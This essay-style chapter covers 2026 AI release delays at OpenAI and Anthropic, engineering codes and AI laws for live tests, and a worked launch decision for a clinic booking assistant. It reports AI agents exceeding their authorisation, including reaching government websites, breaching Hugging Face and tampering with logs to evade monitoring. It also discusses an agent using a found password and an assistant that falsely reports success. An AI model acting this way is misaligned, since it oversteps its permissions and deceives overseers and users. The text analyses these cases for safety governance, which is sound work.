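On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its scope and authorisation and in telling users what kind of work it had done. Jain gave no scores in the statement CBS News quoted. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont reports that the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while CBS News describes it as a choice not to release the model. Neither report gives a new date.

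This decision applied to the public release. OpenAI had separately paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, for instance by accessing government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had more safeguards. That is a restart condition of sorts, but OpenAI itself decides when the condition is met.

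Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. If a user asks an agent to update a customer database and the password has expired, a lazy agent stops. A persistent one might ask the user for a new password, or it might use a colleague's password that it finds in a shared folder. Either approach finishes the job, so both would get full marks on a test that counts only finished jobs.

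This can make a better agent less ready, as an invented example shows. Out of 100 obstacles, an old version gives up at 40, gets past 58 properly and gets past two without permission. A new version gives up at only 10, gets past 84 properly and gets past six without permission. The new version finishes 26 more jobs properly but commits four more unauthorised acts. It is an improvement only if the harm from one such act is less than the value of 6.5 properly finished jobs. That might be true when the agent is tidying a spreadsheet, but it is very unlikely when the agent can reach a bank's payment system.

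A project lead should therefore set a separate acceptance criterion for authorisation, so that better performance cannot make up for weaker control. The delivery robot has the same problem. If its engineers teach it to climb higher kerbs, it will complete more deliveries, but it will also be able to climb back onto the pavement in places where it should never have driven off. The yard test with the dummy would not reveal this, because the old robot could never climb back in those places.

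Poor reporting makes unauthorised persistence worse. If the agent reports only that the database is up to date, the user has no reason to change the colleague's password, and the next test team will not find the incident in the agent's summary.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much more likely to stay within its authorised scope. The new version may have been less likely to do so, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after the September incidents. Scores for both versions on the same test would show which. In either case, approval of one version could not simply carry over to the next.

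### Anthropic's three measures

Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's measures in an essay on 30 November. Several reports ran them together. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, begins by describing a single model whose release and use by staff Anthropic had delayed by six weeks. That cannot be right, because the six-week delay applied to a model whose training had not begun, and nobody can release or use a model that does not exist yet. The passages Johnson quotes from the essay, and the account by Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, separate the measures clearly:

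| What Anthropic held back | Reason it gave | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | To protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment | Smaller-scale internal research | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were not good enough | Sales of existing models | Until the classifiers improve |
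| Full internal use of one frontier model | To test it further and strengthen monitoring and controls | Limited internal use | While that work went on |

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research into making future models more capable. The wait does not apply to safety work. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) describes the wait as an experiment.

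Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one caused the pretraining delay. The stated criterion was a "higher standard of safety" (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), which is much vaguer than OpenAI's definition of Critical. Anthropic was clearer about how it would use the time. It was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, having already moved dozens. Mathur reported that the company had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These details matter more than the date, because a six-week delay makes the next model safer only if people use it to do extra safety work.

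Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner made a similar point about OpenAI's pause in August. She argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, which is different from waiting for a fixed period. Anthropic's delay combines the two, since it has a target month but Amodei said he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. Rojas reported that, as of 3 December, Anthropic had given no firm date for starting the training or releasing the resulting model.

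The timing and scope of the pause on releases are unclear. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently" paused general release of new frontier models, but the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The pause may have begun after that, or it may cover only models more capable than those two. In either case, customers kept the models they already had.

### The pledge Anthropic removed in February

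Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. In February 2026 it removed the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. In its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by Axios, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

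This argument has some force. If the most careful company stops, less careful ones will build the most advanced models, and the company that stopped will have less influence over the industry. But every developer can reason the same way, and then none pauses even if all would prefer a general pause. The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A rival's model may give criminals the same help that Anthropic's would, so withholding Anthropic's achieves less. But if Anthropic's own agents break into a hospital's network, the possibility that a rival's agents might have done it doesn't reduce the harm to the hospital.

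Axios reported that Anthropic said in August it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the prospectus the company filed in October for its public share sale that it would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay to pretraining therefore went further than Anthropic's written commitments required.

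Even so, without the pledge, an engineer who thinks the safeguards are inadequate can no longer point to a promise to stop. She has to persuade the executives each time, and they may be less willing to listen when a rival has just released something better.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find that out. The objection seems right, because a stop rule needs a condition that someone can observe, and no one can observe a change in the chief executive's beliefs.

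### What a delay costs

Competitors kept releasing models while Anthropic waited. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months in most cases, so the delay would use up between 12% and 23% of that. Anthropic may also lose more progress than it would have in a delay of the same length a year earlier. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, ABC News reported. At that rate, losing six weeks of progress is equivalent to losing about 12 weeks a year earlier. Anthropic's smaller-scale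 research would recover some of the lost progress.

Amodei replies that good practice spreads. He writes that Anthropic's safety measures attract job candidates, and that other companies adopt the measures once enough candidates mention them. At least one case supports him, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. A delay is much harder to spread this way, because a rival that copies a six-week delay gives up the advantage the delay gave it, while one that admits evaluators gives up little. Amodei seems to recognise this, because he wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, instead of Anthropic's 14.

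Delay also keeps useful systems from people who would benefit. In cybersecurity this can do harm, because the abilities that made Astra dangerous also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI planned to give trusted defenders access while refusing the same help to everyone else. This compromise works only when the danger depends on who uses the model. It would not have helped with GPT-6.1 Astra, which might exceed its authority no matter who was using it.

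The longest delay with a stated loss came earlier. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. That is his own estimate, but Anthropic was still one of the leading developers in November, so a company of its size could evidently survive a four-month delay, though a start-up might not.

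Pressing on has drawbacks too. By August several people responsible for safety had left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the short tests of o3. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause.

### New shareholders

Anthropic gained public shareholders on 19 November, when it listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. Its valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, Scripps News reported. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of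 risks*) that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

Anthropic's shareholders cannot easily vote for a faster schedule. A single share that the founders control carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors who will make up a majority of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But shareholders can sell their shares, and employees who recommend or approve a launch may own shares themselves. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, thezvi estimates, and it needs growing revenue to pay for that. This need for revenue may be a stronger pressure than any shareholder's vote, because it grows with every month a new model stays off the market.

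Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, but this is poor evidence that investors reward caution. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy, and investors had probably known about the delay since October.

### What outsiders cannot check

Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training begin. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month". The blog takes this to be the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, while Hindustan Times describes it as a pause that was already over. The blog's reading fits the quoted wording better. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so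 Anthropic very probably did postpone something, though this does not show how much safer the next model will be.

The blog also argues that Anthropic's warnings about danger tend to coincide with a product launch or financing event. This is true of the November essay, but Anthropic had so many of both in 2026 that almost any date would have been close to one.

The more serious problem is that companies judge their own safeguards. Anthropic decides when its classifiers are good enough, as OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were. Amodei has conceded that in Anthropic's safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). His remedy is the embedded evaluators, who could check whether a company follows the practices it claims to, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI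 development* in The Indian Express. Johnson reports that Anthropic has let in METR, SecureBio and Accenture on these terms.

thezvi writes that evaluators have so far had less access than employees because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. METR spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was developing its models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Companies have much less reason to withhold a date than their training methods, which they have good reason to protect.

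Anthropic could therefore settle several of these doubts without revealing secrets. It could show the evaluators the plan with the original November date, the standard its classifiers have to reach, and the logs of what each new model did in its first 14 days. It could then let them publish whether it had kept to all three. The classifier standard would be the most useful, provided Anthropic wrote it down before seeing the January results.

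## What professional codes and laws require

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because it was the company's own policy, but project leads and their employers also have obligations they cannot change. Professional codes apply to individuals, while the main AI laws apply almost entirely to companies. A lead whose chief executive orders a launch may therefore have a personal duty to object, even though the law holds her employer responsible for the test.

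### What the codes ask of an engineer

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has the most direct rule for a lead whose managers overrule her. It requires engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate".

Robbie Miller's email to Uber's executives would have satisfied the part of the rule about employers. Roger Boisjoly raised his objections with both Thiokol and its client, NASA, but the rule, read literally, would have required more of him, perhaps a call to the launch director.

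NSPE also forbids engineers to reveal an employer's information without consent, unless the law or the code allows it. NSPE's *Whistleblowing* discusses an engineer who had promised a client confidentiality and then learned of safety violations. He mentioned them briefly in his report but told no public authority, and NSPE's ethics board ruled that failing to do so was unethical. In that case safety outweighed confidentiality, at least when the violations were clear. An unexplained anomaly is a harder case, because the lead may not be able to say which rule the system breaks, if any.

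ACM, the Association for Computing Machinery, calls the public good "the paramount consideration". *The ACM Code of Ethics* requires computing professionals to report signs of risk that might result in harm. If leaders do not act, professionals may need to blow the whistle. Under the code, they should assess the situation before reporting a risk, because careless reporting can itself do harm. They must also tell the appropriate parties about a system's limitations and potential problems. For machine learning, the code requires "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing risks, according to *ACM’s Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals*.

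IEEE, the largest association of electrical and electronics engineers, asks its members to disclose dangers to the public promptly. It also asks them to be, in the words of an earlier version of its code, "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data". A lead could break that rule without saying anything false. If she tells the funder that the delivery robot had no collisions in 1,000 runs, she should add that this result is compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.3%.

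None of these clauses specifies how large a risk must be before an engineer has to report it outside the company. The ACM says its code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". Two conscientious leads could read the same clause and make different decisions.

### Why the codes bind few AI leads

ACM, IEEE and NSPE require every member to commit to ethical conduct, but nobody has to join any of them to write software. An association's harshest penalty is usually expulsion, which would hardly affect a lead whose employer never asked whether she was a member.

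A state licence has more force, because a licensing board can take it away. After walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, the engineers responsible for the design lost their Missouri licences. But most software work in the United States needs no licence, and many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers. The national council of licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people took it. ACM opposed licensing in 1999, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable.

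A licence can also give an engineer power over a project. NSPE forbids engineers to sign plans that do not meet engineering standards, and requires them to notify the authorities if an employer insists that they sign. Where a building project needs a licensed engineer's seal, refusing to sign can stop the work. An AI lead's refusal does not stop a test if a colleague can start it instead. No standard for AI agents is as detailed or as widely accepted as a building code, so she also has less guidance to refer to.

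A code also cannot protect anyone's job, because an ethics board can criticise a supervisor for firing an engineer but cannot reinstate the engineer. In another NSPE case, an engineer rejected a shipment of products, and his supervisor, also a professional engineer, overruled him. When the engineer went to senior management, the supervisor fired him for insubordination. The engineer then told a federal agency about the danger.

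An employer could easily fix part of this by copying the NSPE rule into its employment contracts and naming the outside authority. An employee who followed the rule could then point to a promise her company had made.

### The EU's conditions for a live test

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed rules on live tests of AI. It mostly doesn't apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, but it does cover "testing in real world conditions", meaning temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation. The conditions below apply to such tests of systems that the Act calls high-risk, and the company has to meet all of them. They come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the text as the EU amended it in July.

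| Subject | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Plan | The company describes the test's aims, methods, place, population, duration and monitoring, and submits the plan to the national authority |
| Approval | The authority approves the test; 30 days of silence counts as approval unless national law rules that out |
| Time limit | Six months at most, with one extension of up to six months if the company notifies the authority and explains why |
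| Consent | Participants agree beforehand, with a dated record, and can leave at any time without giving a reason |
| Oversight | Qualified people with enough training and authority supervise the test |
| Reversibility | People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions |
| Serious incidents | The company reports them and takes immediate measures to reduce the risk, or else suspends or ends the test |

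Approval by silence is the weakest of these conditions, because a company can start a test that no official has read about. But the lead must still finish the plan a month before testing starts.

The Act requires consent only from a test's "subjects", whom it defines as people who participate. A patient whose doctor is trying out a diagnostic tool clearly participates, but a pedestrian who meets a prototype car probably does not, although she may be in more danger. Leaving out many such bystanders lets the Act avoid van de Poel's problem with consent, which would rule out almost any test on a public street if they counted as subjects.

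A serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A company must normally report it within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone died and two days if critical infrastructure was disrupted. Before telling the authorities, the company must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule would have been useful for the Therac-25, whose manufacturer modified the machine after an accident that nobody could explain.

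The definition requires actual harm, so a near miss does not count. An attendant could catch the delivery robot's handle forty times without the company having to report anything. The Act therefore gives authorities little of the evidence that might let them prevent an accident.

### Who falls outside, and when the rules start

High-risk systems include AI for certain uses, such as biometric identification, school admissions and the safety of road traffic or water supplies. They also include AI used as a safety component in some regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. Under the European Union's amendments, software counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it only improves convenience or efficiency.

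A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it might give someone terrible advice. Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 in India would probably have fallen outside these testing rules even if it had taken place in Europe. The agent tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 would probably have fallen outside them too, because both companies meant the tests to stay inside simulated environments.

Separate rules cover live tests of high-risk AI in cars, aircraft and now machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets member states allow these tests if they first adopt a framework with a mandatory test plan. The framework must include most of the conditions in the table, but it need not require reversibility. This omission makes sense because no one can reverse a collision, but it removes a protection from the tests most likely to cause collisions. These rules would probably apply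 to the delivery robot if it counted as high-risk, which depends partly on whether machinery law requires an outside body to assess it.

The testing rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. But the EU postponed both the main duties on high-risk systems and the rules that define which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. A company could therefore argue that it has no "high-risk" system to test yet. That argument may fail because the testing article refers directly to the lists of uses and products, so a lead should consult a lawyer before relying on either reading.

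The postponement could also give an executive a legal reason to release a prototype early instead of testing it. A company needs approval to test a system on the public, but if it releases the system before December 2027, it does not yet face the main high-risk duties. Osborne Clarke's text shows that those duties will apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Other product-safety and liability laws would still apply to an early release.

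### What American states ask of the largest developers

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with a delivery robot would fall far below both thresholds. The larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

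The law makes a company's own framework enforceable, which helps a lead when the framework is specific. If the framework requires a test to stop after an agent leaves its sandbox, continuing the test is a violation. If it only commits the company to "take appropriate measures", the lead has little to cite. Enforceability gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague.

California law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. No injuries have been reported from OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. The breach might still qualify because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade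 monitoring, and the agents involved tampered with their logs. OpenAI could contest this, because the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of them.

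New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said it would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The state could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed an audit law. An audit can reveal that a developer ignored its own procedures, but it does not stop a launch unless someone gives the auditor power to block it or makes the launch depend on the result.

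### Protection for people who report

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier lab's project lead may qualify if her job includes managing those risks, but an engineer on another team who sees an alarming log probably does not.

California's SB 53 protects an employee who reports a concern if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. She can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. If the company punishes her, she can sue. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The law does not protect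 disclosures to a newspaper, which is how the public learned about the rushed tests of GPT-4o.

An anomaly that might kill one pedestrian is not catastrophic under this law. Another California law protects employees in general when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal, but a dangerous test may be legal.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was broader. As introduced, it covered contractors as well as employees, and disclosures to regulators, Congress or a supervisor. It also covered disclosures about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no law. This would suit most project leads much better, since few of them work on catastrophic risks.

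### An order to go live with an unexplained fault

Suppose a company has built software that controls the traffic lights at one junction in a European city. In simulation, it twice showed green to crossing streams of traffic for about a second, and nobody knows why. The national authority approved the test plan before this happened. An investor is visiting on Monday, and the chief executive tells the project lead to switch the system on.

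| Text | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NSPE code | She tells the company, and an appropriate authority, that it has overruled her and endangered life | Which authority, and whether she may stay on the project |
| ACM code | She reports the risk and discloses the fault | When to go outside the company |
| IEEE code | She discloses the danger promptly | Whom to tell |
| EU AI Act | The company keeps to all the conditions for a live test | Whether an unexplained fault rules the test out |
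| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nothing, because the company does not train frontier models | – |

A professional code binds the project lead only if she belongs to the association that issued it or has adopted the code, though she can follow it anyway. The codes all support objecting in writing, but none gives her the power to stop the test.

The AI Act does not expressly require the company to explain every anomaly before a test, but two of its conditions could still help her. People must be able to disregard the system's decisions and to reverse them. Drivers cannot disregard a mistaken green light because they cannot tell it from a correct one, and nobody can reverse the crash that follows. The company might meet the reversibility condition with a separate hardware device that turns every light to flashing red when two greens conflict, if it has tested the device. The circuits in the Therac-20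 provided the same kind of protection.

The oversight condition may help her more. It requires that the people who supervise the test have the authority to perform their tasks. If the plan names the lead as supervisor but the chief executive can overrule her on safety, the company arguably does not meet this condition. She could put that argument to him before Monday, since it concerns the legality of the test and not only her opinion of the risk.

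It is less clear whether the company must tell the authority about the fault. The conditions in the Act do not expressly require the company to update an approved plan when a new anomaly appears. The authority can demand information and make unannounced inspections, but it has no reason to do so if it doesn't know about the fault. EU law protects people who report breaches of the Act, so the lead would be better protected reporting a suspected breach of the oversight condition than a general worry. Even if the hardware device prevented a crash every day once the system was live, the company would have no serious incident to report.

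If she worked at a frontier lab in California, the codes would require the same of her, but the legal questions would be whether the launch broke the company's published framework and whether the fault could contribute to a catastrophe. If either was true and her job included managing such risks, SB 53 would protect her if she went to the attorney general. If neither was true, SB 53 would let the company decide whether to launch.

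She should not sign a statement that the fault is resolved, even if the law allows her to. A record that the chief executive ordered the test despite her objection would make it much harder to blame her alone.

### Whether the person who signs should be liable

The AI Act makes the provider, normally a company, liable under existing EU and national law for damage caused during a live test. SB 53 also penalizes developers, not the employee who approved a launch. Some people want the approver to face a personal penalty as well, such as a fine, a ban from similar work or, in serious cases, prison.

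A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but a person has to serve a prison sentence herself. Personal liability would also require a name on each decision, which Uber's records lacked. It would let the lead tell her funder "I could lose my licence", which is more persuasive than "I am uncomfortable with this".

American law already holds executives personally responsible in other fields. Since 2002, chief executives of listed companies have had to certify their financial reports personally, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a warehouse, because he had the authority to correct the problem. He was fined only $250, and the Court allowed a defence for executives who were powerless to prevent a violation. It is odd that chief executives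 do not also have to certify the safety of systems their companies test on the public.

Opponents worry that liability would fall on the wrong person, much as prosecutors in Arizona charged only the operator. An executive could set the date, refuse more testing and leave the lead to sign, and a lead with a mortgage may not feel free to refuse. People also agree less about what a competent AI lead should have done than about how thick a steel beam should be. A jury might therefore judge by hindsight and punish unlucky leads along with reckless ones.

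The most serious objection seems to be that liability could also make records worse. Suppose that after an accident, a lead has a 10% chance of conviction if the log does not mention the anomaly, and a 60% chance if it shows that she knew about it. Logging the anomaly would make her six times as likely to be convicted. Some leads would stop asking their engineers to log anomalies, and the next team would not be warned about them.

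This is a good reason not to punish someone simply because a test she approved went wrong, but it doesn't justify protecting a person who deletes a log, signs a statement she knows to be false or orders a test after a blocking evaluation has failed. The law could target those acts, and treat a missing record at least as severely as a damaging one. It should also hold responsible whoever had the power to decide, as the Court did with the supermarket president. If the chief executive overrules the lead, his name should replace hers on the decision, and he should answer for the added risk.

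Under such a rule, Thiokol's engineers would not have been liable, because they objected and had no power to make the decision. The managers' liability is less clear, because they overruled the engineers but seem to have believed the seals would hold. A court would have to decide whether that belief was honest and reasonable, and the record of that evening would be its best evidence.

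## A go/no-go decision worked through on paper

This example is invented, but its documents are modelled on real ones. A start-up has built an AI assistant that books clinic appointments by text message. Its funder will release the next payment if the assistant goes live with 500 patients at an English clinic on 11 June. These patients have long-term conditions and book often, so the company expects about 2,000 bookings during the ten-week pilot. On 1 June, the project lead learns that in 2,000 trial bookings the assistant booked the wrong patient three times and reported success each time. Nobody knows why. The company spends £10,000 a week on wages and has enough money for nine weeks.

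### The anomaly entry

NASA recorded more than 50,000 hardware problems during the Apollo programme. Adams (1974), in *Apollo Experience Report*, lists what engineers had to report, including the symptom, the test under way and the conditions at the time. If they wanted to fly without correcting a problem, they also had to state what would happen if it recurred. For medical software, US regulators want to know how a company discovered an anomaly, according to McCarty (2023), in *FDA’s final guidance for device software functions tightens requirements for anomalies*. The lead's entry combines these items:

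| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | A-17, opened 1 June |
| What happened | In 3 of 2,000 trial bookings, the assistant booked someone other than the patient who asked, then reported success |
| How we found it | A tester noticed one case. A script then compared all 2,000 requests with the appointment records and found two more |
| Version and conditions | Build 0.9.4, on a copy of the clinic's system with 12,000 invented patients and up to five conversations at once |
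| Evidence kept | Conversations, appointment records and server logs. The logs do not show which patient number the assistant sent |
| Pattern | In two cases the two patients shared a surname. In the other they had nothing obvious in common |
| Attempts to reproduce | 600 replays of the three requests, one at a time, with no failure |
| Rival explanations | The assistant picks the wrong person from a list of similar names, or two simultaneous conversations swap patient numbers |
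| What would tell them apart | Log the patient number at every step. Run similar names one at a time, and dissimilar names together |
| Harm if it recurs | One patient has no appointment and does not know it. Another receives a message giving the first patient's reason for the visit |
| Disposition | Blocks any booking that no person has checked. Bounded for the pilot if receptionists confirm every booking and pass a rehearsal |
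| Owner and next review | Project lead, 8 June |

The 600 clean replays do not rule out a recurring fault. If the fault strikes at random in 0.15% of bookings, the team had a 41% chance of seeing no failure in 600 attempts. If the fault comes from simultaneous conversations swapping patient numbers, replaying requests one at a time could never reveal it. The replays do make it less likely that similar names confused the assistant, because the same names should have confused it again at least occasionally.

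The missing patient numbers are the most useful thing to fix. The test system completes about 700 bookings a day, so at the observed rate the team can expect roughly one new failure a day. With better logs, the team has a good chance of finding the cause before 11 June, but the lead cannot count on that.

Under Apollo's rules, no flight could launch with an unexplained problem. NASA could fly with an uncorrected problem only if engineers understood it and could show that a recurrence would not harm the mission. In *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling*, Leveson and Katz (2004) similarly recommend finding the cause, then establishing the worst that could happen, and then analysing whether the system is safe. They warn that an organisation that skips these steps can accept almost any anomaly and then call it normal.

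By either standard, the assistant should not book appointments alone. A strict reader would also reject the supervised pilot, since the team still doesn't know the cause. But Adams himself recommended relaxing the Apollo rule for less critical equipment. An assistant that can only suggest a booking is much less critical than one that can make it, so the lead's decision seems reasonable if the receptionists' check works.

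### What three errors in 2,000 mean

The observed error rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, with a 95% interval from about 0.03% to 0.44%. A trial of this size would produce three or more errors only 2.5% of the time if the true error rate were at the lower limit, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper limit.

The lead should therefore expect about three errors in 2,000 live bookings, though the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from one to nine. The actual number could fall outside that range by chance. Even if the true rate is 0.15%, there is a 5% chance that the pilot will have no errors, and people would then remember the launch as a good decision.

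If the fault depends on simultaneous conversations, a busy Monday morning could also be much worse than the trial.

### Four options

| Option | Benefit | Cost | Who bears the harm | Can it be undone? | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go as planned | The payment arrives, and patients can book at any hour | No extra work before launch | Patients, including some outside the pilot | A booking can, but a late diagnosis or a disclosed secret can't | The live error rate, but only if someone checks the bookings |
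| Receptionists confirm every booking | The payment may still arrive on time | About 33 hours of staff time, or £600, and slower replies | Receptionists, through extra work, and patients if a check fails | Yes, until a receptionist confirms | The live error rate, and how patients word their requests |
| Demonstrate on recorded cases | The funder sees the assistant handle real requests | The payment may be late, and the clinic must permit use of its records | Nobody, unless the records leak | Yes | Errors on past requests, but not how patients react |
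| Delay three weeks | Time to look for the cause and test a repair | £30,000 in wages, and the payment may be late | The company's staff, and patients who struggle to book by phone | The company can't recover the time | Possibly the cause |

The team would learn little from going ahead as planned, because the assistant reports success when it fails. Someone would have to check every booking to measure the error rate. If the clinic is going to do that anyway, receptionists might as well check each booking before the patient receives the confirmation.

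A demonstration on recorded cases is the safest way to show the funder something on 11 June. But it would not meet the funder's condition of going live or show whether patients notice mistakes.

The delay is attractive if the team uses it well. After a repair, 2,000 error-free trial bookings would show only that the error rate was probably below 0.15%, which is no better than the rate observed before the repair. Showing that it was below 0.03% would take 10,000 error-free bookings, or about two weeks on the test system. That leaves one week to find and fix the cause of the errors.

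A short delay can also turn into a series of short delays. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight. Several thrusters failed on the way, and NASA later brought the capsule back empty. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the programme had been within six months of a planned launch date for 41 of the 60 months before the flight. NASA's administrator said more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Central Florida Public Media, *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission*, 2026). If the lead chooses a delay, she should ask for the full three weeks at once and say what has to be true by the end of them.

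Confirmation by receptionists, the second option in the table, seems best here because it protects patients at low cost and may satisfy the funder. It has to work whatever the cause turns out to be, so the clinic should remove the assistant's permission to create appointments and let it only suggest them. A receptionist should compare each suggestion with the name and date of birth that the patient typed, using the clinic's own screen rather than the assistant's summary. A script could make the same comparison, and eventually should, but nobody has tested one on real patients' messages.

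The receptionists' attention is the weak point, because at the observed rate they would see a wrong patient only about once in 667 bookings, or once every three weeks. Uber's operators lost concentration under similar conditions. The lead can test the receptionists in a rehearsal by planting 60 wrong bookings among ordinary ones. If they catch all 60, then by the 3/*n* rule they probably miss fewer than 5%. People are more careful in a rehearsal, so she should keep planting a few errors, with invented patients, during the pilot.

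### What an expected-cost sum leaves out

Someone at the start-up could use the figures above to argue for starting the live test as planned. Suppose correcting a wrong booking costs £150. Three would cost £450, compared with £600 for the receptionists' time and £30,000 for a delay.

But suppose one wrong booking in 100 delays the diagnosis of a serious illness, and the company values that harm at £1 million. Three wrong bookings then have an expected cost of about £30,000, and nine about £90,000. Launching as planned now costs far more than paying the receptionists. This change in the ranking depends on the 1 in 100 rate and the £1 million value, and nobody has measured either.

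In its guidance on medical-device software, the FDA warns that the likelihood of a software failure is often hard to estimate, and that an unrealistically low estimate can lead a company to choose the wrong safeguards. The agency suggests that in some cases a company should assume the failure will happen and concentrate on its consequences. For the clinic, this means asking what happens to a patient whose appointment does not exist. If her only protection is that she may notice a missing reminder, the safeguards are inadequate.

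Accurate figures would still leave a moral problem. The 500 patients in the pilot agreed to use the assistant, but it could mistakenly book any of the clinic's 12,000 patients. In an expected-cost calculation, £150 of harm to a volunteer counts the same as £150 of harm to someone who never heard of the pilot. The company's gain can also cancel out a patient's loss, although the patient receives none of the money.

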